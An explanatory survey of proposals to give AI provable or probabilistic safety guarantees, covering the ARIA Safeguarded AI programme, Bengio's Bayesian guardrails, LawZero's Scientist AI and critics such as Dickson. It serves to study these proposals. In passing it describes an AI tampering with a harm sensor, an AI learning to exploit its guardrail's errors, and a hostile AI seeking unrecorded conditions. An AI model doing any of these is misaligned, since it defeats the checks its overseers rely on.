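Engineers often express an invariant as a barrier function, a formula whose value is zero or less in the starting state, is positive in every forbidden state, and can never go from zero or less to positive. For a tank at level x, |x − 515| − 65 works when the pump is off and |x − 470| − 70 works when it is on. More complicated systems need more complicated functions, and an AI can train a neural network to serve as one. The verifier then has to check that the network meets the same conditions.

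### Certificates that allow a small risk

The certificate guarantees that, within the model, the tank never breaks the limits. But a burst pipe might drain far more than 50 litres in a minute. Suppose the engineers replace the fixed bound with the weaker assumption that in any minute, whatever has happened before, the chance of demand falling outside the 20–50 litre range is at most one in a million. The AI can no longer prove that the tank never fails, but it can still prove an upper limit on the probability of failure.

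One way is to give every state a risk score. Let the score be 1 once demand has gone outside its range, which cautiously counts every such event as a failure. Until then, let it be one millionth for each minute left in the day. With m minutes left, the score either jumps to 1, with a probability of at most one in a million, or falls to (m − 1)/1,000,000. On average, therefore,

next score ≤ 1/1,000,000 + (m − 1)/1,000,000 = m/1,000,000,

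which is the current score. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale. If it is also never negative, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is no more than its starting value. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the probability of failure during the day is at most 0.00144, or about one day in 700.

A failure on the first day would be consistent with this certificate, but would show that the absolute certificate's model was wrong. The limit also grows with time, reaching 0.53 for a full year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a fixed period and verifying it again before it continues. Daily certificates would not reduce the tank's total risk over the year, but they would give engineers a chance to stop if the model no longer fitted.

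Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar calculation for doubt about the model itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37%. The formula is a theorem, but somebody has to estimate ε and defend the estimate.

### How strong each part can be

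Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three components by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | none (0); an opaque trained simulator (1) | learned causal models that people can test (2); causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | a proven simplification of the laws of physics (4); no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world (5) |
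| Specification (0–7) | none (0); the intuitions of human judges (1); ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets (2) | hand-written rules for limited properties (3); logic with learned parts for human concepts (4); rules that AI writes and people audit (5) | hand-written rules for comprehensive properties (6); everything people might want in any context (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | none (0); various kinds of testing (1–3); automated searches for failures (4–5) | searches that would cover every input if they ran for ever (6–7) | the same with a known measure of what remains unchecked (8); a sound limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero (9); the same with a proof short enough for people to check (10) |

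They say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The water tank's absolute certificate would rate 10, because a person can check its four cases, but its specification would rate only 3. A high grade for one part does not make up for a low grade elsewhere. A perfect proof about an opaque simulator establishes something about the simulator, which may not resemble the world. (Learned models at level 2 can include Bayesian estimates of several competing theories.)

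Because any model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that checks the model's assumptions while the system runs. If the tank's meter recorded a demand of 80 litres in a minute, the absolute certificate would no longer apply, and the monitor would hand control to a simpler backup. The backup must also be trustworthy, because switching the system off may be dangerous, as it would be for the controller of a moving car.

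### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, had the chance to put these ideas into practice as director of the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme plan of May 2026, says the original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for releasing powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI produces.

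The programme had separate branches for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. Nine British teams were starting work on applications in the spring of 2025 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single founding team for machine learning (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025).

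ARIA never chose that team. It cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

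ARIA then changed the applications branch as well. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, existing projects on physical systems would run to completion, but work on cybersecurity would replace the planned second phase. The agency had hoped to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, but AI had advanced so fast that it no longer believed developers might keep high-risk models from being openly available.

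ARIA (2026) reported in April that Dalrymple, after almost three years in charge, had handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had worked on it with him and is another of the 17 authors. He stayed on as a technical adviser. In her revised plan, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has therefore largely given up on establishing gatekeepers as the way to deploy powerful AI, and now concentrates on making software and infrastructure harder to attack.

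Much of the programme's work so far has been on foundations. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams designing languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates, including one at the University of Birmingham working on supermartingale certificates. An applied team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models, which supplies the first of the three components. ARIA has also committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Teams that build security-critical software can apply by 31 October 2026 for another £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

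The demonstration that ARIA most often cites is an older programme called HACMS, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led it. Its teams built formally verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. The verified components included seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* puts the effort of verifying seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

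HACMS is good evidence that proofs can keep attackers out of a real machine. But its proofs were about what the software does, which is much easier to model than what happens to people when an AI acts. ARIA is betting that AI can reduce the work of such proofs enough to make them practical for much larger systems. Dalrymple's preferred test case was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use.

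### What the advocates concede

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged in 2023 that some parts of their scheme did not exist yet. No AI could verify code fully automatically, though they expected one soon. There was also no framework for provably compliant hardware, which would have to limit the errors that arise when engineers treat a physical device as a computation.

Tegmark and Omohundro think that large neural networks are too messy to verify, so they would have AI rewrite what the networks have learned as ordinary code. They worry that an AI might need general intelligence at the human level or above to explain its own knowledge this well, which some researchers think would be too late. They propose instead that a second AI study the first one's network and extract its algorithms, and they believe research on this is progressing quickly.

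Dalrymple and colleagues concede that proving even fairly simple properties of software takes much specialised labour. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and they warn that models derived from physics would need immense computing power. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They also warn that if engineers replace "harm" with something easier to measure, an AI may exploit the difference.

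Supporters of proving safety in a world model have two replies to critics who think the world is too complicated to model. The first is that an AI that could carry out an elaborate plan to take over would itself need accurate predictions, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models should be possible too. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but the AI's model might be one that no person can read, and the supporters' framework ideally requires one that people can audit. The second reply is more convincing. Every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

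They also think partial success would be worthwhile. Proving that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, doesn't require a general definition of harm.

Dalrymple himself has become pessimistic about the timing. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that, while still running the ARIA programme, he told The Guardian that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He said the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

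## Answering with Bayesian probabilities instead of proofs

The water tank's certificate depended on a single model of customer demand, but engineers are rarely sure that one model is right. A Bayesian system can use many models, weight each by how well it fits the evidence, and estimate the probability that an action will cause harm.

The same method helps with vague words such as "harm". A Bayesian system can spread its probability over several interpretations instead of committing to one formal definition, and it can treat an action as risky if it would be harmful under a plausible interpretation.

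### Why the average risk can mislead

Suppose an AI proposes raising the pressure in a water main. If the pipe is intact, the chance of a burst is 0.001. If it is corroded, the chance is 0.3. The engineers start with a 25% probability of corrosion, and then an inspector reports that the pipe is intact. Inspectors report this for 90% of intact pipes but also for 30% of corroded ones, because they can examine only a few stretches. Bayes' rule gives

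P(corroded | report) = (0.25 × 0.3) / (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.9) = 0.1.

The average risk of a burst is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309.

If the utility allows any action with a risk below 0.05, this one passes. The average is the right figure for predicting how many of a thousand such pipes would burst. But the risk to this particular pipe is either 0.001 or 0.3, so the average is not an upper limit on it. If the pipe is corroded, the utility has accepted six times the risk it meant to allow.

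Using the most pessimistic theory instead would block every action, because someone can always think of a theory that makes an action disastrous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a theory that is both pessimistic and plausible. Their rule multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. For the pipe, the products are 0.0009 for "intact" and 0.03 for "corroded". The rule therefore uses the corrosion theory's harm probability of 0.3, which is above the 0.05 threshold, and blocks the action.

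### What the bounds guarantee

Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data, the true risk is never higher than the figure this rule uses. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the system's theories are all distinct, and that the true theory is among them with a prior above zero. Under these conditions the posterior of the true theory tends towards 1, so from some point on it is the most probable theory. If the rule picks a different theory after that point, that theory has a lower posterior but at least as large a product, so it gives harm a higher probability than the true theory does.

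The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and the rule can fail before that point. A corroded pipe has about a 1 in 400 chance of getting five clean reports in a row. After five clean reports, the posterior probability of corrosion is 1 in 730, and the products are about 0.0010 for "intact" and 0.0004 for "corroded". The rule now picks "intact" and allows an action with a 30% risk.

Independence is also an unrealistic assumption for an AI that acts, because each action affects what it observes next. For dependent data the paper has another rule:

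1. List the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it.
3. Block the action if any theory that remains gives harm a probability above the threshold.

If α is 0.1 or less, the corrosion theory stays on the list after the single clean report, and the rule blocks the action. With a larger α, the rule allows the action.

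This rule's guarantee holds from the first observation. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the list. While it is on the list, the true risk cannot exceed the highest risk on the list.

The proof uses a supermartingale, like the tank's daily certificate. Here the quantity that never rises on average is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. Suppose the pipe really is corroded, so this quantity starts at 1/0.25 = 4. With probability 0.3 the inspector reports an intact pipe, the posterior falls to 0.1 and the quantity rises to 10. With probability 0.7 the inspector reports corrosion, the posterior rises to 0.7 and the quantity falls to 10/7. On average,

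0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 10/7 = 4.

The chance that it ever reaches 40 is therefore at most 4/40, or 10%, so there is at least a 90% chance that the posterior of the true theory always stays above 0.025, however many reports arrive. In that case, an α below 0.025 keeps the true theory on the list.

This protection requires a smaller α as the number of theories grows. With a thousand theories that start out equally probable, 90% confidence requires an α below 0.0001, so the list may include theories that the evidence has almost ruled out. Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require the list. It divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the true theory. For the corroded pipe this gives 0.03/(0.1 × 0.25) = 1.2, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

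Another difficulty arises if the system learns about harm only through a recording device, such as a sensor that reports bursts. While the sensor works, the theories "harm means a burst" and "harm means that the sensor reports a burst" predict the same data, so no amount of data can change their relative probabilities. If the sensor fails, the data will favour the wrong theory because they come from the sensor. A small enough α keeps both theories on the list while the sensor works. The guardrail could then block a first attempt to tamper with the sensor, if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

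### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the payout. The agent can see each arm's features but must infer the list from noisy payouts. Each feature is either on the list or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, all equally probable at the start. A game lasts up to 25 pulls, but the machine explodes if a payout exceeds a fixed limit. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

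The experimenters compared four guardrails over 10,000 games at several risk thresholds:

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the true risk, which a real system would not know | almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Uses the average risk | no explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds; generally earned less than the guardrail with the true risk |
| Uses the list, with α near 0 | blocked almost everything, so few explosions and little reward |
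| Uses the list, with α near 1 | blocked little, so frequent explosions |
| Uses the largest product | about as cautious as the list with α near 0 |

Even knowing the risk exactly does not help if the threshold is too high. At a risk of 0.1 per pull, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

For middling values of α, the list did about as well as the simple average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The theorem guarantees nothing at those values. Because each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, the guarantee applies only when α is below about 0.001, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. Large values of α had a worse fault, because the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of an explosion was 0.5, even though it overestimated the risk of most actions.

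The bounds are correct, but in this test they were too cautious to be much use, even though the simulation included the true theory, which is the hardest of their requirements to meet. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor could show the agent harmless actions.

### Turning claims into evidence

The slot machine's payouts were all facts, but most of what people have written is not fact, so an AI that learns about the world from text has to allow for writers who are mistaken or lying. LawZero, the Montreal research organisation where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio works, is developing Scientist AI to do this. *Safety from Honesty*, the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, gives a mathematical form to the system, which he had proposed with other colleagues in 2025.

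The design begins by rewriting the training data, a step that LawZero calls contextualisation. The sentence "the pipe is intact" becomes "the inspector's report of 3 May states that the pipe is intact", which is true even if the report is wrong. Whether the pipe is intact becomes a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the system must infer from its observations. Treating the report this way in the calculation above raised the probability of an intact pipe from 75% to 90%. A system that took the report as fact would have raised it to 100% and put the risk of a burst at 0.001.

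The advantage is clearer when a claim is repeated. Suppose ten newspapers copy the inspector's claim. They would have copied it whether or not the pipe was intact, so they add no evidence. A system that counted each copy as another inspection would put the odds of an intact pipe at more than 500,000 to 1. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with statements that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat them, but a model trained on contextualised data would mainly learn more about the people who make them.

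Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proven statements enter the data as facts. By default, everything else is recorded as something somebody said, with the source and date. This includes sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", which becomes a record that a certain person said "Hello!". The system has to explain that record but has no reason to imitate it.

Most topics have many claims and few measurements, so the system could learn the wrong meaning for its factual statements. "The pipe is intact" might come to mean "people would say that the pipe is intact". To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require that whenever a source asserts X, the system consider "X is true" as one possible explanation of the assertion. They expect the factual meaning to prevail because one fact can explain many reports more simply than a separate explanation for each. They acknowledge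 that this is an assumption and propose testing it, for example by checking whether a statement's probability stays the same when it is paraphrased or translated.

### The Predictor, the Explainer and the guardrail

A neural network called the Predictor takes a statement and its context and returns a probability. Its training objective reaches its minimum only when every answer equals the posterior. The Predictor starts from random weights instead of an existing language model, because the guarantees assume that it has learned only from contextualised data.

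The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can use explanations proposed by another trained component, the Explainer. For example, the Explainer might propose "the pipe is corroded" when the question is about the risk of a burst. The Predictor then estimates how probable corrosion is, and how probable a burst is with and without it. The system combines these estimates as in the calculation of 0.0309. It can also show the explanations to users.

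Fornasiere and colleagues compare this arrangement to a prover and a verifier. In their terms, a "generator" may produce misleading arguments as long as a neutral "estimator" judges them. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a proof checker is a short program that people can read, whereas the estimator is a large neural network that has to be part of the trusted base. Omissions also matter more here, because an Explainer that never proposed corrosion could make the estimated risk far too low, while a bad prover can't make a checker accept a falsehood by leaving something out.

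Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the designers set the threshold at 1:

- If releasing the answer raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002, the log-odds rise by 0.69 and the system answers.
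- If it raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01, they rise by 2.31 and the system abstains.

The Predictor estimates harm by averaging over theories, and in the pipe example that average allowed the pressure increase. Bengio and colleagues rely on a conservative threshold to make up for this. The guardrail also depends on silence being the safe option. In a hospital, where withholding a warning about a drug could kill someone, the designers would need a different fallback. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of threshold in such cases to separate analysis.

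### What the accuracy argument proves

Bengio and colleagues assume, without proof, that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior as training continues. This means that for any margin, however small, the share of real queries on which the Predictor differs from the posterior by more than that margin falls towards zero.

Unjustified confidence therefore becomes rare. If a Predictor gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, its answer is off by more than 0.05, so these cases become rare if errors of that size do. The same argument works for any other pair of cut-offs in which the first is higher than the second. The proof is only a few lines long, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that such errors become rare. The training objective gives some reason to believe this, because only the posterior minimises that objective, but experiments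 would have to show whether a real network gets close enough.

Designers who know the size of the approximation error can allow for it. If the Predictor is within 0.02 of the posterior and they want the posterior risk below 0.05, they should accept only answers below 0.03. This is possible because the prior and the data determine a single value for the posterior, even if nobody can calculate it exactly.

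The guarantee concerns the share of queries that get confidently wrong answers, so it does not protect any particular query. If one answer in 100,000 is confidently wrong, a service that handles a million queries a day gives ten such answers daily. The share could also be much higher among queries chosen by an attacker, a problem the paper leaves for future work.

### Why the answers may still be false

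A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could still be wrong about the world, and the prior is one reason. A theory with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues want a very broad prior covering every causal model that language, mathematics or computer code can express, and giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. But a broad prior can still give the true theory a very low probability. A theory that starts at one in a billion needs about 30 independent observations, each twice as probable under it as under its rivals, to reach even odds.

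If none of a system's theories is true, more data will make it more confident in a false one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the system considers only the theories that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 90% of the time. If the system starts with equal priors, then after ten heads in twenty tosses it gives the 60% theory a probability above 99.99%. With independent data, the posterior settles on whichever theories are closest to the truth, as Bengio and colleagues note in the 2024 paper. That may be good enough for predicting coin tosses, but the closest available theory of an industrial process might fail to predict an accident.

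There may also be too little evidence to decide between theories. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, Scientist AI averages over them and does not try to find out which is right. This is deliberate, since a system that sought to run experiments would be pursuing a goal. But the corrosion estimate then stays at 10% until somebody else digs up the pipe. The data may also be biased. The accuracy argument assumes that the data become steadily more informative about the world, and the analysis by Bengio and colleagues does not cover data deliberately selected to mislead.

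The calculation also becomes infeasible as the number of statements grows. A computer can easily check 1,024 theories about a slot machine, but 300 true-or-false statements have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and Scientist AI is meant to handle far more statements than that. It therefore has to estimate the average from a small sample of explanations. If a dangerous explanation has a posterior probability of 1 in 1,000, a hundred random samples have about a 90% chance of missing it. The Explainer should do better because it learns which explanations are relevant, but it might never sample an explanation it has learned to overlook.

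Amortised inference, the usual way to reduce the computation needed, trains a network to estimate the answer quickly instead of calculating it each time. The 2024 paper cites earlier work that did this for causal networks and for language models as a sign that the method is feasible. It also warns that an AI whose actions the network judges might learn to find the network's errors. Panigrahy and Sharan's limits on what error-free systems can answer have a counterpart for calibrated systems, so more computing power would not remove every obstacle.

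### What LawZero has built

The slot machine simulation, whose code is public, tests only the 2024 rules. The two 2026 papers on Scientist AI report no experiments. *Safety from Honesty* specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and leaves empirical testing to future work. Another theorem in that paper, on how rarely training would produce a dangerous Predictor, also rests on untested assumptions. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said the work was under way and that they planned to evaluate each component at increasing scales.

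Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment that would take fewer resources: fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data with the Scientist AI objective. This could show whether the method improves safety or accuracy over ordinary training, though it would not meet the conditions of their guarantees.

### Do current models give consistent probabilities?

Direct answers from a well-trained Predictor should agree with those it reaches through explanations. This agreement is called the law of total probability:

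P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z),

where z runs over the possible explanations. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current language models, none of them trained by LawZero's method, already obey this law.

In one of the test items, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The model sees their track records but does not know whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. Exact calculation gives a 0.258 probability that the newspaper is careful. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if it is and 0.374 if it is not, so

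0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked each model for all these probabilities in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. Other items concerned faulty machines, the effects of battery charging, and chains of claims about invented people and companies. Some items gave every number, and others used words such as "usually". The main measure was the gap, in log-odds, between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other probabilities. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

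Some of this gap may be noise from the wording of the question, so Potash asked part of the set in three wordings to estimate how much persisted:

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Average error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.38 | 500 |
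| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.50 | 1,100 |

(The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because its formula gives more weight to large errors.)

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within about two percentage points of consistency on average. This is encouraging for LawZero because it shows that a neural network can come close to satisfying the law on problems of this kind. But it also means consistency alone would not distinguish Scientist AI from the models it is supposed to improve on. The weaker models did much worse when the target was a chain of claims described in words, with gaps as large as 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

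Longer reasoning did not make the models more consistent. The two most consistent models reasoned the least, and when different wordings led a model to reason longer about the same question, its answers were no more or less consistent.

The persistent gaps are a problem for any system that builds answers out of many smaller judgments. Averaging repeated answers reduces noise but does not remove a persistent error. A fixed correction would not work either, because the size and direction of the error varied from item to item. One purpose of the Explainer is to improve accuracy, but working through explanations did not reliably do so. For every model, the indirect answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in fewer than half of the cases. LawZero's training might change this, since its objective penalises such inconsistencies, but Potash did not test a model trained that way. The estimates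 of persistent gaps come from only 57 items, so their intervals are wide.

The gap may be more useful as a reason to abstain. A system can calculate it without knowing the right answer, and in every model the direct answers with large gaps had two to five times the average error of those with small gaps. Part of that difference is inevitable, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But a small gap does not guarantee accuracy. If the engineers' 25% prior for corrosion is badly wrong, a system that starts from it can give perfectly consistent answers that are all wrong.

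One of the rarer mistakes is directly relevant to the guardrail, which has to predict what would happen if the system took a certain action. Potash asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if technicians charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. The right answer was 0.605. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Most of those came from an older production line, whose batteries did better under slow charging. DeepSeek gave the right figure for every part of the calculation when asked for each one separately. GLM made the same kind of mistake on the same item.

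## The case that proofs cannot cover the physical world

Even the proof for the simple water tank assumes that the pump adds 60 litres a minute, that customers never draw more than 50, and that the gauge works, all of which somebody measured or guessed. If the gauge sticks at 500 litres, the pump never starts, and nine minutes of heavy demand take the tank below its lower limit, even though every line of the proof is still correct. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that such problems will prevent anyone from proving strong guarantees against the major dangers of AI in the near term.

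### Dickson's argument

A proof connects symbols to other symbols. To apply one to a drone, engineers need premises about how the drone and its surroundings behave, and the natural sciences supply only approximate ones. Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. They didn't prove that the landing would succeed, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer.

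Mars missions have failed about half the time, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

He expects the dangers of advanced AI to be much harder to model than a landing, because nearly all of them involve people. An accurate model would also need accurate data about the world's initial state, which can be the most expensive part of the work. He uses self-driving cars to judge how far the methods have come. Developers have spent heavily on these cars and lives are at stake, but none comes with a proof that it won't crash.

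Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will do much of the modelling. Dickson replies that human experts have already put millions of hours into these problems, so adding many more workers of the same ability may not solve them. He says an AI far beyond human ability might, but by then it would be too late. He did expect AI to get better at finding proofs, and the Lean formalisations of 2026 support that prediction. They are weak evidence about modelling the physical world, because mathematical proofs don't require physical measurements.

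### Could anyone prove that a DNA sequence is harmless?

The sceptics' favourite example is a DNA synthesiser that works only if there is a proof of safety. Dickson says that predicting precisely what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The simulation would also need detailed starting data about the body. By 2024, scientists at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain. That map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

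Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such proofs would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and he likes formal verification. But he objects that if a proof relies on a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches the world.

Nora Ammann, who now runs ARIA's programme, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a guarantee needs a prediction that errs on the safe side, which is much easier to make than an exact one. To show that a virus can't infect people, scientists could check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. If the virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds on their surfaces, this would take 90,000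 small simulations, each covering a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. Because the test errs on the safe side, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

This is a good answer to the claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough. But scientists would still need a complete list of surface proteins and a reliable model of how proteins bind, and Ammann concedes that the full scheme is too hard at present. The answer also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, whether or not a virus could get in.

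In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser can't make anything else. Checking a sequence against the list requires no knowledge of biology. A list of permitted sequences is also stricter than a list of forbidden pathogens, which would let a newly invented pathogen through.

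Most of Dickson's argument about biology fails against this version, but the board's judgement is still an unproved premise, and researchers who need a new sequence must wait for the board. Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that the synthesiser in the laboratory matches the one in the proof and has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing fault. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular device, though she admits that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. That is still a premise about the physical world, but inspecting one device is far easier than modelling a human body.

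### Conservative models

Engineers have always worked with models they know to be inexact. Ammann's general reply to the sceptics is that a model can be true without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even if nobody knows what the exact temperature will be. The tank's certificate worked this way, since it required a range for customer demand but no information about individual customers.

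This largely answers the demand for complete starting data, but the need to show that reality stays inside the range remains. Ammann's own example is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three imaginary springs. This was good enough to beat most human players, but, as she says, nobody had certified how large the error could be. Losing a point because the springs were slightly wrong is tolerable in table tennis, but a safety guarantee needs a certified bound on the error.

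A cautious model doesn't always give a useful guarantee either. If the tank's engineers allowed for any demand from 0 to 1,000 litres a minute, their model would almost certainly be true, but no controller could pass verification.

Hatfield-Dodds replied to Ammann that it was "risible" to claim anyone could make such models both sound and informative for the problems that matter. He called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong. Another commenter thought this unfair because Dalrymple and colleagues had published their framework less than a year earlier. ARIA's programme might have settled the matter, but it has since moved most of its effort to cybersecurity, so Hatfield-Dodds's challenge remains open.

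He also argued that monitoring a system for departures from its model would be pointless if people had a real guarantee. This goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. But a monitor helps only if it detects a departure early enough for a backup to act, and that is another claim about the physical world.

### Guarantees with probabilities

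Dickson accuses the supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that Dalrymple and colleagues allow the specification to include a probability of harm, as the tank's daily certificate did. That certificate assumed at most a one-in-a-million chance of abnormal demand in any minute.

The reply corrects Dickson's description, but somebody still has to justify the one in a million. Suppose the utility checks its records and finds no abnormal minute. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in a million, it needs about three million normal minutes, because

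0.999999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

That is 5.7 years of data, and the calculation assumes that the minutes are independent and that future customers will behave like past ones. A water company may well have such records, but nobody has them for an AI more capable than any before it. A hostile AI could also look for conditions that the records don't include.

### People

Dickson thinks misinformation may be even harder to model than a virus. A chatbot's developers can't know whether a user will post its answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so they don't know whose minds to model. They can't easily define misinformation either, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

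Ammann doesn't contest this. She considers her approach unsuitable for chatbots, chaotic systems, and problems that depend on what individuals do. It suits electrical grids and supply chains, where scientists understand the processes well and the behaviour of many people averages out.

One of her commenters asked what a cautious model of human psychology would look like. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate anyone, and limiting the AI to shorter messages. But nobody knows the right number, and a limit of 1,000 bits would allow about 125 characters of plain text, which is enough for a convincing lie.

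Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann's best answer is that proofs could secure so much software and infrastructure that hostile people or AIs would have far fewer ways to cause a disaster. That would be valuable, but they could still use persuasion.

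### Checking outputs without verifying the network

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that nobody can verify the neural network inside a modern AI, since even a small model with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is far too large for the available tools. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, so they would check what the network produces instead. His objection therefore rules out proving that a large language model is free of dangerous tendencies, but it doesn't apply to a gatekeeper that checks a finished design.

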